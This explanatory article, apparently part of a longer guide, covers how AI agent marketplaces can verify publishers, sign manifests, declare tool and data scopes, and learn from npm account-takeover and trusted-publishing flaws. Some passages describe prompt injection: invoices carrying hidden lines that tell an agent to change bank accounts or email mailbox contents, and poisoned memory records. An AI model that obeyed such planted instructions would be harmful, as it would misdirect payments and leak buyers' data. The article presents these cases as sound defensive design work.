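# How an AI agent marketplace can check publishers, sign manifests, test behaviour and undo actions

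## What an agent marketplace has to check, and why one review is not enough

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. An agent marketplace is a catalogue of such programs from outside publishers, together with the tools and written instructions that agents use. Cloud companies and AI developers run the best-known ones. The operator decides what appears in the marketplace and on what terms, and buyers tend to take a listing as a sign that someone has reviewed the product. It is hard to know how far buyers can rely on a review of an agent, because an agent can act differently on two identical requests and parts of it can change after the review.

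Most agents now on sale run on a large language model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Software they call the harness turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model. Other software, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools and sometimes to a memory.

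Suppose a small software firm sells an agent to finance departments. The agent reads the buyer's purchase orders and one mailbox where suppliers send their invoices. It matches each invoice to an order and drafts payments of up to €5,000. No money moves until somebody releases the draft.

### What is for sale, and who takes part

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks sellers to classify their products as either agents, which carry out tasks on their own, or agent tools, which are the functions and services that agents call. Where a product runs matters more to whoever has to check it than which of these categories it belongs to.

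A hosted agent runs on the publisher's servers, and the buyer gets an account or a connection but never sees the code. A packaged agent is a set of files that the buyer downloads and runs. A tool server offers functions to other people's agents, commonly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. It can also be packaged or hosted. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to do a kind of task. The MCP Registry, the official catalogue of tool servers, lists both packaged and hosted servers. Lebedel explains in *The MCP Registry* that the catalogue's record for a packaged server points to a file in another public store, while the record for a hosted server gives only a web address because there is no file.

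Sellers also bundle these products. A plugin for Anthropic's assistant Claude can hold MCP connectors, skills or both, according to Blanco's *Anthropic abre el portal de plugins para Claude* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced a public beta in which a tool server delivers skills alongside its tools. A buyer who approved such a server for its tools may also receive instructions from it.

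Each of these products involves five parties. For the invoice agent, the publisher is the software firm that lists the agent and is responsible for it. The marketplace carries the listing, and the finance department is the buyer. A model provider supplies the language model, usually over the network. Tool providers run the mail service and the accounting system that the agent uses. One company can hold several of these roles. For example, AWS (2025) lists agents from its partners and also sells a hosting service on which customers can run them.

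Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) argue in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that the model provider and the agent's builder share responsibility for safety, since the builder has to vet outside data and add safeguards for when the model fails. A marketplace adds common rules. Reid and colleagues call this federated governance. Each organisation governs its own agents under a framework that all of them accept, and no participant has access to everyone else's systems. The marketplace operator can therefore demand evidence from a publisher, or remove its listing, without access to its servers.

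The buyer also does its own checks. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, quotes the head of Drata, a compliance software company, who says a single security review has 50 to 60 requirements. Part of the evidence is typically a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. This is useful evidence about the company, but a company with excellent controls can still sell an agent that misreads invoices.

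The buyer no longer has to be a person, either. Amazon now lets companies give purchasing agents a budget and set rules for which purchases need human approval. Its stated reason is speed. An agent that buys a product in minutes will rely on whatever machine-readable information the listing offers, so errors in the listing can do more harm.

### How large the marketplaces are

The published counts measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully added together. AWS expected 50 partners when it opened its section for agents and tools in July 2025, but it started with 900. By July 2026 the section had more than 3,400 listings, according to *Software growth* (Albertson, 2026), part of a series produced with AWS. Microsoft reported more than 4,000 in November 2025, but that figure covers "AI Apps and Agents" combined. In June 2026 it described the same marketplace more broadly still, citing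 tens of thousands of cloud and AI solutions and millions of commercial customers (Microsoft, 2026).

The MCP Registry is larger and much more open. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project behind the standard, launched it in preview in September 2025. Lebedel paged through its public interface on 20 August 2026 and counted just over 23,700 servers. The registry checks who controls a name but leaves security scanning to others, so these are records rather than vetted products.

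The evidence for the size of Anthropic's catalogue is thinner. *Claudeを「置き場」にしてしまう発想* (claudenewsjp, 2026), a blog post, cites a BleepingComputer headline that put it at more than 2,000 plugins and connectors in September 2026. OpenAI gives an audience figure instead. Its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) invited outside developers to launch their products inside ChatGPT, to 1.2 billion weekly users. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) described the aim as an app store for AI.

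Far more agents are in use than any catalogue lists. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents inside a company, since it launched in May 2026.

Human reviewers can do only so much at this scale. At one working day per server, a single pass over the MCP Registry would occupy about a hundred people for a year, and by then many of the servers would have changed. New products also arrive in batches. *New in Microsoft Marketplace* (Viswanathan, 2026) introduced 155 offers of all kinds in one May 2026 update. So most of the checking has to be automatic, and an operator has to choose what its human reviewers look at.

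### Why the same agent can act differently

Engineers call a system non-deterministic when the same input can lead to different results. When people talk about agents, they use the word for four separate things, and only the first is strictly randomness.

A language model writes its output one token, or word fragment, at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, and the software around it turns the scores into probabilities and draws one. If token *i* has score *z<sub>i</sub>*, the usual rule is

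$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. Suppose the invoice agent has reached a doubtful invoice and only two continuations are in play, "draft" with a score of 3 and "flag" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 it drafts the payment 88% of the time and flags the invoice for a person 12% of the time. At 0.5 the split is 98 to 2. Pushing the temperature to zero makes the software take the top score every time, which removes the draw, though small rounding differences in the provider's hardware can still tip a near tie.

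Small chances of failure add up over a long task. If a run has 20 steps and each independently has a 0.99 probability of going as intended, the whole run goes as intended about 82% of the time. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (consistent success across repeated trials). One successful demonstration is evidence of capability but very little evidence of reliability.

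The model that makes an agent's decisions can change even when the publisher's own code stays the same. The model provider may update or retire the model behind a given name, or the publisher may switch to a cheaper one.

Tools and data change as well. A tool provider might reword the description the model uses to decide when to call a tool, or a supplier might adopt a new invoice layout. Data carries an extra danger for agents because a model receives instructions and the material it reads through the same channel. An invoice could contain a line telling the reader to use a new bank account, and the model might obey it. This is prompt injection, which Wibowo and Polyzos treat as a basic weakness of agents that read outside content. They add that an agent with long-term memory can store a malicious record and act on it in a later session, so a record stored weeks earlier may cause a bad payment.

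An agent's behaviour can also change with how users word a request. One clerk types "match this week's invoices" and another types "clear this week's invoices", and the second wording may lead the agent to draft payments for invoices that match nothing. The inputs are different, but a buyer who thinks of them as the same request will see the agent as inconsistent. Reid and colleagues count sensitivity to small changes of wording among the known weaknesses of language models. Behaviour can also change when a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once. The software then has to drop some of the text, and Wibowo and Polyzos warn that this may include the safety instructions at the beginning.

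Random sampling, model changes, tool and data changes, and varied input each require different work. Running one test repeatedly will show the variation caused by random sampling, but it will not deal with a model change next month. Somebody has to learn of that change and test again. Tool and data changes require fixed versions where possible and monitoring where not, and varied input requires a wide set of test cases. A single review before listing can catch only the problems that occur during that review.

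### Fixing a version in place: hashes, signatures and attestations

Reviews of ordinary software packages are more reliable. When a developer publishes version 2.4.1 of a library to npm or PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python code, the reviewer can read the same bytes that every later user of that version will run. Ordinary software can still change after review, since many packages fetch data from elsewhere and online services have long changed without notice. But much more of an agent's behaviour depends on things outside its package. Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentHub*, a design for a public registry of agents, that agents combine tools while they run and keep changing over time. Even when the buyer has every file in an agent's package, the agent may send each decision to a model on someone else's servers.

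Software registries have good methods for showing that a file is the one somebody reviewed, and agent marketplaces can use them too. The simplest is the hash, a short string that a standard calculation produces from a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 hexadecimal characters whatever the size of the file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the invoice agent's package today matches the one in the review record, the package has not changed.

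A hash doesn't identify who made the file, so the publisher also signs it using a pair of mathematically linked keys. The publisher uses a secret private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and gives out the public key so that anyone can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but that person may not belong to the company named on the listing, or may have stolen the key. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires a signature on every package.

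An attestation applies the same technique to a claim. For example, a test laboratory signs a statement that lists the tests it ran, the date, the result and the hash of the version it tested. The claim applies only to that version. Pautsch and colleagues suggest copying a format from SLSA, a security framework for software supply chains. The format standardises signed evidence of the checks that someone has performed on a file.

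*Trusted Distribution and Authentication of AI Agent Artifacts* (M M, 2026) proposes combining such tools into a check before execution. The buyer's system would run a file only after confirming its publisher, authenticity and origin, and that nobody has revoked it. This would stop a tampered package, but only if somebody makes the comparison, and that step is easy to omit. Lebedel notes that, for one type of bundle, the MCP Registry stores the publisher's hash without checking it and leaves the check to the client software at installation.

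A buyer of a hosted agent has no file to compare. The publisher can sign a description of what it runs, and the hash will show whether the description has changed, but no signature can prove that the server matches the description.

### Four questions for the operator

Reid and colleagues name four governance practices that multi-agent systems put under strain: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation. A marketplace faces four questions that cover much the same issues. Each needs its own evidence, and a good answer to one does not answer the others.

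A publisher check ties a listing to a person or organisation that the marketplace operator can identify and hold to account. It does not prove that the product is safe, because an identified company can still publish a carelessly built agent or a skill that contains harmful instructions.

*What may it do?* A manifest is a machine-readable file that declares the agent's version, model, tools, permissions and data scopes (which data it may read or change, and for what purpose). The invoice agent's manifest would declare access to the one mailbox and the purchase orders, and permission to draft payments of up to €5,000. A clear, signed manifest does not prove that anything enforces these limits. If the buyer's accounting system gives the agent a login that can draft payments of €50,000, the manifest alone will not stop it from exceeding €5,000.

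*Does it behave as declared?* The operator or a third party can run the agent many times, compare its actions with the manifest and count how often it succeeds. Suppose it matches 98 of 100 test invoices correctly and never tries to open a second mailbox. That is good evidence of how this version behaves with the same model and tools on similar invoices, but it does not prove that the agent will do as well after the model provider's next update.

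An operator or buyer can find out what an agent did and undo it if there is a reliable record of each action and a working way to reverse it. But someone still has to notice the mistake in time. If an agent drafts a payment to a stranger's account on Monday morning, deleting the draft takes a moment. By Friday, an accountant may have released the payment.

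## Verifying who the publisher is

A publisher can prove four things to a marketplace: that it controls an online account, that it controls a domain name, that it exists as a company, and that the person filling in the form is authorised to act for it. A listing marked "verified" may rest on any of these, and an impostor who fails one check may easily pass another.

### What each proof costs and which impostor it stops

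| Proof | How the publisher gives it | Cost | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of an account | Logs in through a service such as GitHub | Free, a few minutes | Publishing under someone else's account name | A new account with a similar name |
| Control of a domain | Puts a code in the domain's records or on its website | Perhaps €10 to €20 a year, plus some technical work | Publishing under a company's real web address | A lookalike domain |
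| Existence of a legal entity | Gives a registration number, which the operator looks up | Registration fees, and staff time for the operator | An invented company | Borrowed details of a real company |
| Authority to act for the entity | Supplies a letter from a director, or confirms through a contact the operator found independently | Hours or days on both sides | An outsider posing as the company | A forged letter or a dishonest director |

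Each proof is harder to fake than the one above it, but doesn't include the earlier ones. Many company registers are public, so anybody can copy a firm's registration number into a form. Looking up the company adds little until the operator links the applicant to it, for instance by phoning a number from the register. Domain control is weaker evidence about the people involved, but software can recheck it every day at almost no cost, while company papers are usually checked only once. All four proofs concern only the publisher, so the program that later connects to the buyer's systems needs its own identity.

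### How the MCP Registry ties a name to a publisher

The MCP Registry verifies publishers through their accounts and domains. Every publisher has to log in, and the login method determines which names the publisher may use. Suppose the firm offers its invoice-matching function as a tool server, has a GitHub account called "invoicefirm", and owns example.com.

To log in with GitHub, the firm runs a publishing program that prints a web link and a code. Someone at the firm opens the link and enters the code, and GitHub confirms to the registry which account that person is using. The registry then accepts only names that begin with io.github.invoicefirm/.

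When a GitHub account belongs to an organisation, the registry now lets only the organisation's owners publish under its name. Previously, any member could publish a server in the organisation's name or overwrite an existing one. Owners can't yet use the interactive login to publish for an organisation, because the token GitHub issues for it can't read memberships. The Model Context Protocol project tells them to use a personal access token that can read their role, or to publish from a build system.

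GitHub Actions is GitHub's build system, a service that assembles, tests and releases software automatically. During a release, it issues a token, a short signed statement that identifies the repository (the store of a project's code) and the workflow (the script that runs the release) making the request to publish. The registry checks GitHub's signature on the token, which soon expires, so the firm has no long-lived password to lose. This exchange uses the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. Model Context Protocol supplies a ready-made workflow that logs in this way and publishes each time a developer tags a new version. The registry again permits only the GitHub name. Because the token identifies a repository and a workflow rather than a person, an organisation that publishes this way has to watch who can change the workflow.

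To publish under a name based on its domain, such as example.com, a firm creates a key pair and puts the public key in a text record in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. The record must be at example.com itself, not at a subdomain. At login, the publishing program signs the current time with the private key, and the registry fetches the record and checks the signature. The firm can then publish under names beginning with com.example/.

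In the last method, the firm puts the same public key in a file at a fixed address on its website. The registry's own servers fetch the file and do not follow redirects to another site. The publisher gets the same name as with the DNS method, but the proof is a little weaker because a web design agency that can upload files to example.com could pass this check without access to the domain's DNS records.

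A buyer who sees com.example/invoice-matcher therefore knows that the publisher controlled example.com when it logged in, but still has to know that example.com is the right domain. Singh, in *The State of MCP Registries*, found that typosquatting (publishing under a name that differs from a known one by a letter or so) persists in the registry despite its login rules.

The registry does little else, and users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation", according to Model Context Protocol. The registry's maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work. They leave up servers that are buggy or have security vulnerabilities, and they expect other registries to be more selective. GitHub runs one of these other registries. To be included, a publisher first lists its server in the official registry and then emails GitHub to request inclusion, according to GitHub's *How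 to find, install, and manage MCP servers*.

### What Microsoft and AWS ask for

The large commercial marketplaces also check the company. Microsoft requires anyone who publishes an agent to have an account in its partner programme, and it verifies the applicant's ownership of the email address, their employment and the business. Employment is some evidence that the applicant has authority to act for the company, though many employees have no right to make commitments for it. Microsoft repeats the verification when a publisher joins a new programme or changes its legal details.

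A separate step, publisher verification, links the agent's registration in Microsoft's identity system to the verified company account. It is free and typically takes a few minutes once the company account is in order. A blue badge then appears on the listing and on the screen where a user grants the agent access. Microsoft writes that the badge gives users and administrators "greater confidence in your agent", but the check only covers whether the organisation is authentic.

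AWS has built up its seller checks in stages. *Document history*, the change log of its guide for sellers, records an extra know-your-customer step (the kind of identity check banks carry out on new clients) in May 2024. In April 2025 AWS added a template for a letter in which a company permits someone to open an account on its behalf. Such a letter is more direct evidence of the person's authority than proof of employment. In June 2026 AWS added permissions for managing "seller verification evidence".

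AWS also lets software makers authorise a partner to create and manage their listings. This is convenient for a small firm, but the verified seller and the maker of the agent can then be different companies. A buyer who relies on the seller's verification should ask which company was checked and which is responsible for faults.

### When someone steals a verified account

An attacker who takes over a publisher's account benefits from every check the publisher has passed. The package registry npm has the longest record of such takeovers. In 2025 a self-replicating program called Shai-Hulud spread through dozens of npm maintainers' accounts. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reported 195 affected packages and more than 500 malicious versions. The week before, attackers had put malware into 18 packages belonging to one maintainer.

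One campaign targeted maintainers whose packages have very large audiences. In the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland, one of them describes being approached by someone a little too professional and urgent, who wanted him to install "review software" from a direct download link. A popular agent that can draft payments would presumably be at least as attractive a target.

GitHub, which owns npm, responded by making stolen credentials less useful. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced limits on how long publishing tokens last, the end of an older type of token, and a move to passkeys, which are login keys that work only on the genuine site. According to the security company Socket, the new token lifetime is seven days by default and 90 days at most.

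GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a later change that separates uploading from releasing. An automated system can use a stage-only token to submit a new version, but a maintainer has to approve it with a second login factor before anyone can install it. The token keeps some other powers, such as moving the labels that tell users' software which version to install, so a thief might steer people back to an old version with a known security flaw. Starting in January 2027, npm aims to block direct publishing through tokens that skip the second factor. An agent marketplace could copy this arrangement fairly easily by having the invoice firm's build system upload a new version and a named person at the firm release it.

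Short-lived tokens from build systems remove the stored password, but an attacker who compromises the build can still steal them. This happened in an attack on the software project TanStack, which SLSA (2026) analysed in May. The attacker proposed a code change, and one of the project's workflows ran it with the trust of the real repository. The code planted a poisoned file in a cache that the release workflow later loaded. When a genuine release began, the planted code read the token from the machine's memory and published directly to npm. The attack contradicts npm's documentation for trusted publishing, its version of the OIDC method, which describes the tokens as ones that "cannot be extracted or reused". The sample workflow in that documentation now includes the comment "never use caching in release builds".

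The Red Hat attack in June 2026 needed less ingenuity. Someone used a compromised maintainer account to add a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches, or side copies, of the code. The workflow obtained valid tokens and published more than 30 packages containing a program that steals credentials. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* points out that every trust control in the path passed. npm accepted the packages, their signed build records were valid, and the rules protecting the main branch were never triggered. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid build records.

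The records in these cases correctly identified where the package came from, but a package can come from the publisher's repository without the publisher's approval. An operator can reduce this risk by accepting releases only from a protected release environment that requires a person's approval, which npm's documentation recommends, and by requiring the kind of staged release described above.

### Lost keys, lapsed domains and new owners

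A lost key is a minor problem if the publisher still controls its domain. The publisher makes a new key pair, replaces the public key in its DNS record and logs in again. If a key is stolen, the publisher has to make sure the old record is deleted, not just add a new one. Model Context Protocol explains that the registry tries every valid key it finds at the domain. The thief's key should therefore go on working as long as the old record is in place.

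Expiry dates would limit the harm when an organisation forgets to remove an old key. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (Rodriguez, 2026) proposes a design for naming agents in which each organisation publishes its keys at a fixed web address, with a start and end date for each. An old key then lapses even if nobody removes it.

Domains lapse too, and this is more dangerous. If the firm forgets to renew example.com, a stranger can register it, publish a new key and pass the domain check without forging anything. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported a similar weakness in August 2026. Researchers had found references to unclaimed names on 120 domains, in files that websites provide to guide AI systems. Anyone could claim such a name and wait for an agent to install whatever they put there. A marketplace can protect its listings by monitoring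 domain registration dates. If a listing dates from 2025 but its domain's current registration began last week, the operator should freeze updates until it has spoken to the publisher.

The sale of a listing is harder to detect because the new owner may legitimately receive the accounts, domain and keys, in which case no technical check fails. In Rodriguez's design, the domain that vouches for an agent is part of the agent's identity, so if the agent moves to the new owner's domain, verifiers treat it as a new agent. But if the domain is sold with the product, the identity stays the same. Only a contractual duty to report changes of ownership covers that case, backed by a fresh check of the company and a notice to buyers. Buyers need the notice because a finance department that gave one firm access to its supplier mailbox has not agreed to give it to another.

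For an auditor, when and why the publisher was last checked matters more than whether it was checked at the start. A good record would show which of the four proofs the publisher gave, when it gave them, and what event would make the operator ask for proof again.

### The npm flaw: a sound method that trusted a name

Trusted publishing became generally available on npm in July 2025. A maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow may publish a package, and npm accepts short-lived tokens from that workflow. In June 2026, Bloom Security reported that an attacker could use the feature to publish new versions of someone else's package without stealing any credential.

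Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, reports that npm recorded the permitted repository by its name, in the form owner/repository. GitHub also gives each owner and repository a permanent number that survives renaming. Its tokens carried those numbers, but npm did not check them. When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, the old name could become free. An attacker could then create a new repository under that name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and receive permission to publish.

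According to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026), npm ignored the permanent number only until the first successful release from the repository. The exposed packages were those whose maintainers had set up trusted publishing but never used it. GitHub also retires the names of some heavily copied repositories, and Bloom excluded those repositories from its count.

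Even so, Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. Its researchers carried out the whole attack on their own package, and the resulting release had a valid signed build record that pointed to the attacker's repository. That repository had taken over the expected name, so a reader who compared only names would have noticed nothing. Myers does not know whether anyone used the flaw for a real attack.

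GitHub confirmed the report within three days and announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing set-up now expires unless the maintainer completes a first release within two days. That release binds the set-up to what npm calls the repository's "immutable identity". To point an existing connection at another repository, maintainers must delete it and create a new one. npm still relies on the repository's name for up to two days, so the fix reduces the risk without eliminating it. According to Zorz, GitHub has not said whether it bound older set-ups retroactively. If Myers's account of the first release is right, the ones already in use were safe anyway.

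A researcher, Tal Skverer, disclosed the problem of recycled GitHub names in February 2025. To fix it, GitHub (2026) announced in April 2026 that its tokens would include permanent numbers in the field that cloud providers check. The first version joined the name and the number with a hyphen, which GitHub names may also contain, so someone could register an organisation called, say, "acme-123456" and match the new-style identity of the real Acme. Boost Security Labs reports that GitHub switched the feature off about an hour after one researcher disclosed this flaw, and later brought it back with an @ sign as the separator.

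npm could have asked maintainers for the permanent numbers from the start. It does so for CircleCI, another build service, and users find it a chore. In a forum thread titled *NPM Trusted Publishing integration is way too much of a hassle*, one participant sketched an alternative in which npm would match the name once, store the number behind it, and from then on compare only the number. This is close to what npm does now. The participant worried that it would look insecure to users, who would see releases arriving from a repository whose name no longer matched.

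An agent marketplace that lets publishers log in through GitHub must choose whether to identify them by username or by a permanent account number. If a publisher renames its account from "invoicefirm", someone else may be able to take the old name. The MCP Registry's login instructions describe names based on the GitHub username and mention no permanent number. A buyer or auditor can ask any operator whether the right to publish passes to whoever takes over a publisher's account name.

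### Whether strict checks shut out small publishers

Volunteers write much of the open-source software that agents depend on, and some prefer to stay anonymous. A marketplace that demands a company registration from everyone will lose these people, along with hobbyists and students. Technical requirements can also be a burden. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, at one point advised against trusted publishing for high-value packages, partly because maintainers had to set it up by hand for each package.

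A known identity does not guarantee good conduct either. In June 2026 someone published at least seven npm packages that imitated tools from Anthropic, OpenAI and others and collected login data from the machines that installed them. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* traced them to a security company. A check of the company register would not have kept that company out, but it would have given the victims somebody to pursue.

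The usual approach is to make the checks stricter as a product requests more permissions. A tool that converts dates and sees no private data could be listed with only an account login. One that reads a mailbox might need a verified domain and a contact who answers. The invoice agent drafts payments, so its publisher should prove that the company exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. This approach also keeps costs reasonable, because the operator's staff only have to check the companies behind the riskiest products.

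Graduated checks have a particular weakness with agents, because a skill that requests no permissions can still contain instructions that steer the agent that loads it. If the invoice agent loads an anonymous skill for reading Italian invoices, the skill's author gains some influence over an agent that can draft payments of €5,000. The operator can't base the level of checking for a skill only on the permissions it requests. It could require stronger proof from the publisher of anything that a payment agent loads, or let an identified organisation vouch for an author who wants to stay anonymous. The second option keeps the volunteer in the marketplace and gives the buyer someone to call, provided the organisation has read the skill.

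## Declaring tools and data scopes in a signed manifest

An operator that checks publishers more strictly when they request more access for their products needs a reliable list of the tools and data scopes requested for each product. The publisher supplies that list in the manifest. Once the publisher signs the manifest and the operator stores its hash, neither can change the file without the other being able to tell.

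### The fields a manifest needs

The identifier and version together must point to exactly one release. An identifier under the publisher's verified domain, such as com.example/invoice-agent, connects the manifest to the earlier check of the publisher. The version should be a number that the publisher never reuses. A word like "latest" doesn't work because its meaning changes with every release.

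The manifest should give the model's provider, name and dated or numbered version. Many providers also offer a general name that always points to their newest release, so an agent that uses it can change models while its manifest stays the same. If the agent switches to a second model when the first is busy, the manifest should list both.

The model receives the publisher's standing instructions, often called the system prompt, before any request from a user. For the invoice agent, they might include "Flag any invoice that matches no order." Deleting that sentence could do more harm than adding a tool, yet few formats have a field for instructions. Publishers often regard the instructions as a trade secret, but they can put a hash of the text in the manifest and show the text itself only to the operator's reviewers.

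Each tool needs a name, a version and a hash. The hash should cover the tool's description as well as its code, because the model reads the description to decide when to call the tool. For a tool that runs on someone else's server, the publisher may be able to hash only the description, and the manifest should make that clear.

Data scopes should be as narrow as the task allows. "Email" is too broad for the invoice agent, which reads one mailbox and doesn't need to send anything. Software can restrict an agent to one mailbox, but it usually can't tell why the agent reads a message. Stating the purpose in the manifest is still useful, because an auditor who finds suppliers' details in the publisher's marketing database can cite it as evidence of misuse.

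A list of permitted network destinations limits where data can go if something goes wrong. It provides less protection than it appears to if a permitted service can forward data elsewhere, as any mail server can.

Limits on spending and actions should cover a period as well as a single action. If the only limit is €5,000 per draft, an agent could split a fraudulent €50,000 invoice into ten drafts.

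Dependencies are the code libraries, skills and other agents that the agent relies on. A skill belongs on the dependency list, with its version and hash, even if it requests no permissions, because its text becomes part of the agent's instructions.

Pautsch and colleagues compare such a file to the permission list of an Android app, which the operating system checks when the user installs and runs the app. A marketplace could similarly use manifests to flag agents that request more access than their task requires. For example, a reviewer should at least question why an invoice agent requests access to the calendar.

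### What existing formats leave out

Four recent formats cover parts of this list. Pautsch and colleagues designed a manifest for AgentHub, their proposed registry. An agent card is a file that describes an agent under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for passing tasks between agents. Publishers submit a record called server.json to the MCP Registry. In *WebAgents*, Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues (2026) propose agent.pkg, a signed package that users download and run with their own model and tools.

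| Field | AgentHub manifest | A2A agent card | MCP server.json | WebAgents package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier and version | Yes | Name and version | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Possible as a dependency | No | No | Required abilities only; the user picks the model |
| Instructions | No separate field | No | No | Yes, in full |
| Tools | Permissions, and links to tool lists | No | Only in optional extra data | Yes |
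| Hash for each tool | Not specified | No | Required for one package type | For packaged files, not outside services |
| Data scopes | Yes, under permissions | No | No | Types of data; the user picks the source |
| Network destinations | Yes, under permissions | Own address only | Own address only | The user's software sets them |
| Spending or action limits | As free text | No | No | Tokens, calls and time, but not money |
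| Dependencies | Yes | No | Points to a package | Skills and schemas inside the package |

The agent card and server.json have the most gaps because they are meant to help software find and reach a service. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must contain a name, a description, a version, the addresses where the agent accepts work, the formats it takes and returns, and a list of skills. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", and Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, says skills consist of names, tags and examples. The invoice agent's card could therefore list "match invoices" without showing that the agent can also draft payments.

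According to the Model Context Protocol, a server.json file contains the server's name, its location, the commands that start it and some descriptive data. Stacklok, which makes software for running tool servers, lists the tools in its entries only in a section for extra publisher data. A buyer comparing two servers can't count on both having that section.

AgentHub's manifest comes closest to the full list, with explicit permissions for network access, files, tools and data handling. It also records the version's current status, such as active or revoked, and sets a policy on what test evidence to expect and how long it stays fresh. A marketplace could use both fields, and the other formats lack them. Some of the manifest's limits are less useful because they are written as ordinary sentences. The published example, for an agent that reviews code, includes the constraint "No direct writes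 to main branch", but a program that has to block an action needs something more exact, such as a number or a function name.

The WebAgents package separates what a package requires from what it may do, a distinction every marketplace should adopt. A package for reviewing scientific literature can state that it needs a search service, but only the user's own software can grant access to one. The package carries no executable code and no passwords. This protects the user's resources but makes agents harder to test. The same package can give different answers with different models, so a test result applies only to the combination of package and model that the tester used. Fenoglio and colleagues leave real payments and spending controls to future work, so the format can't yet describe the invoice agent's most important limit.

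In all four formats, the publisher writes its own list of tools or skills. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose that each tool's provider should sign a credential for the agent that uses it. The accounting company, for example, would certify that this particular agent may create payment drafts. A buyer's software would check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to the agent presenting it, and whether the permission falls within the agent's overall limits. A publisher could no longer advertise a tool it had no right to use. However, InterSAGE is still only a design, and it would require every tool provider to take part.

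### A careful manifest and a careless one

The invoice agent's manifest could look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "id": "com.example/invoice-agent",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "model": {"provider": "example-lab", "name": "model-5", "version": "2026-09-14"},
  "instructions": "sha256:9c41...",
  "tools": [
    {"name": "mail.read", "version": "2.1.3", "hash": "sha256:51be...", "covers": "code and description"},
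    {"name": "orders.read", "version": "1.8.0", "hash": "sha256:e07a...", "covers": "code and description"},
    {"name": "payments.draft", "version": "4.0.2", "hash": "sha256:b3d2...", "covers": "description"}
  ],
  "data": [
    {"source": "{invoice_mailbox}", "access": "read", "purpose": "find supplier invoices"},
    {"source": "purchase orders", "access": "read", "purpose": "match invoices to orders"},
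    {"source": "payment drafts", "access": "create", "purpose": "prepare payments"}
  ],
  "network": ["{mail_server}", "{accounting_server}", "api.example-lab.example"],
  "limits": {"eur_per_draft": 5000, "eur_per_day": 25000},
  "dependencies": [
    {"skill": "italian-invoices", "version": "0.9.1", "hash": "sha256:77fa..."}
  ]
}
```

The buyer fills in the entries in curly brackets at installation, because the publisher signs one manifest for all its customers and can't know each customer's mailbox address. The buyer should also keep a hash of the completed values, because changing one could direct the agent to the managing director's mail.

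A publisher in a hurry might submit this instead:

```json
{
  "id": "com.example/invoice-agent",
  "version": "latest",
  "model": "any",
  "tools": ["mail.*", "accounting.*"],
  "data": ["*"],
  "network": ["*"]
}
```

The asterisk is a wildcard that stands for anything. Both files describe an agent that can match invoices, and the two agents would look the same in a demonstration.

| Event | Careful manifest | Careless manifest |
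|---|---|---|
| A hidden line in an invoice tells the agent to email the mailbox's contents to a stranger | The agent has no tool for sending mail | The agent may send mail, to any address |
| The accounting service adds a function that releases payments | Out of reach until the publisher issues a new version | Available to the agent from the first day |
| A forged invoice asks for €48,000 | Too large for one draft; split drafts stop at €25,000 a day | No limit |
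| The publisher moves to a cheaper model | Requires a new version | Requires nothing |
| A forged invoice asks for €4,800 to a new bank account | Allowed | Allowed |

The middle column applies only if some software enforces the manifest whenever the agent calls a tool. The bottom row shows that a limit on the amount does not restrict the recipient. The publisher could restrict the recipient too by adding a rule that drafts may go only to bank accounts already on file.

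Publishers may prefer wildcards because they avoid having to issue a new manifest after every small update. An operator can discourage this by treating a wildcard as a request for everything it could cover. A publisher that asks for `accounting.*` would then face the same checks as one whose agent releases payments.

### Signing the file

Two programs can write the same manifest with different field orders or line breaks, which produces different hashes even though the content is the same. The signer therefore first converts the manifest to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it. For JSON, the text format of the examples above, the usual standard is RFC 8785, which sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and sets how to write numbers. Version 1.0 of the A2A protocol requires RFC 8785 for signed agent cards.

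The software should also reject a manifest in which a field appears twice. If one line sets the limit at €5,000 and a later line sets it at €50,000, the reviewer's program may use the first and the buyer's program the second, and the signature will be valid in both cases. The WebAgents software rejects such files.

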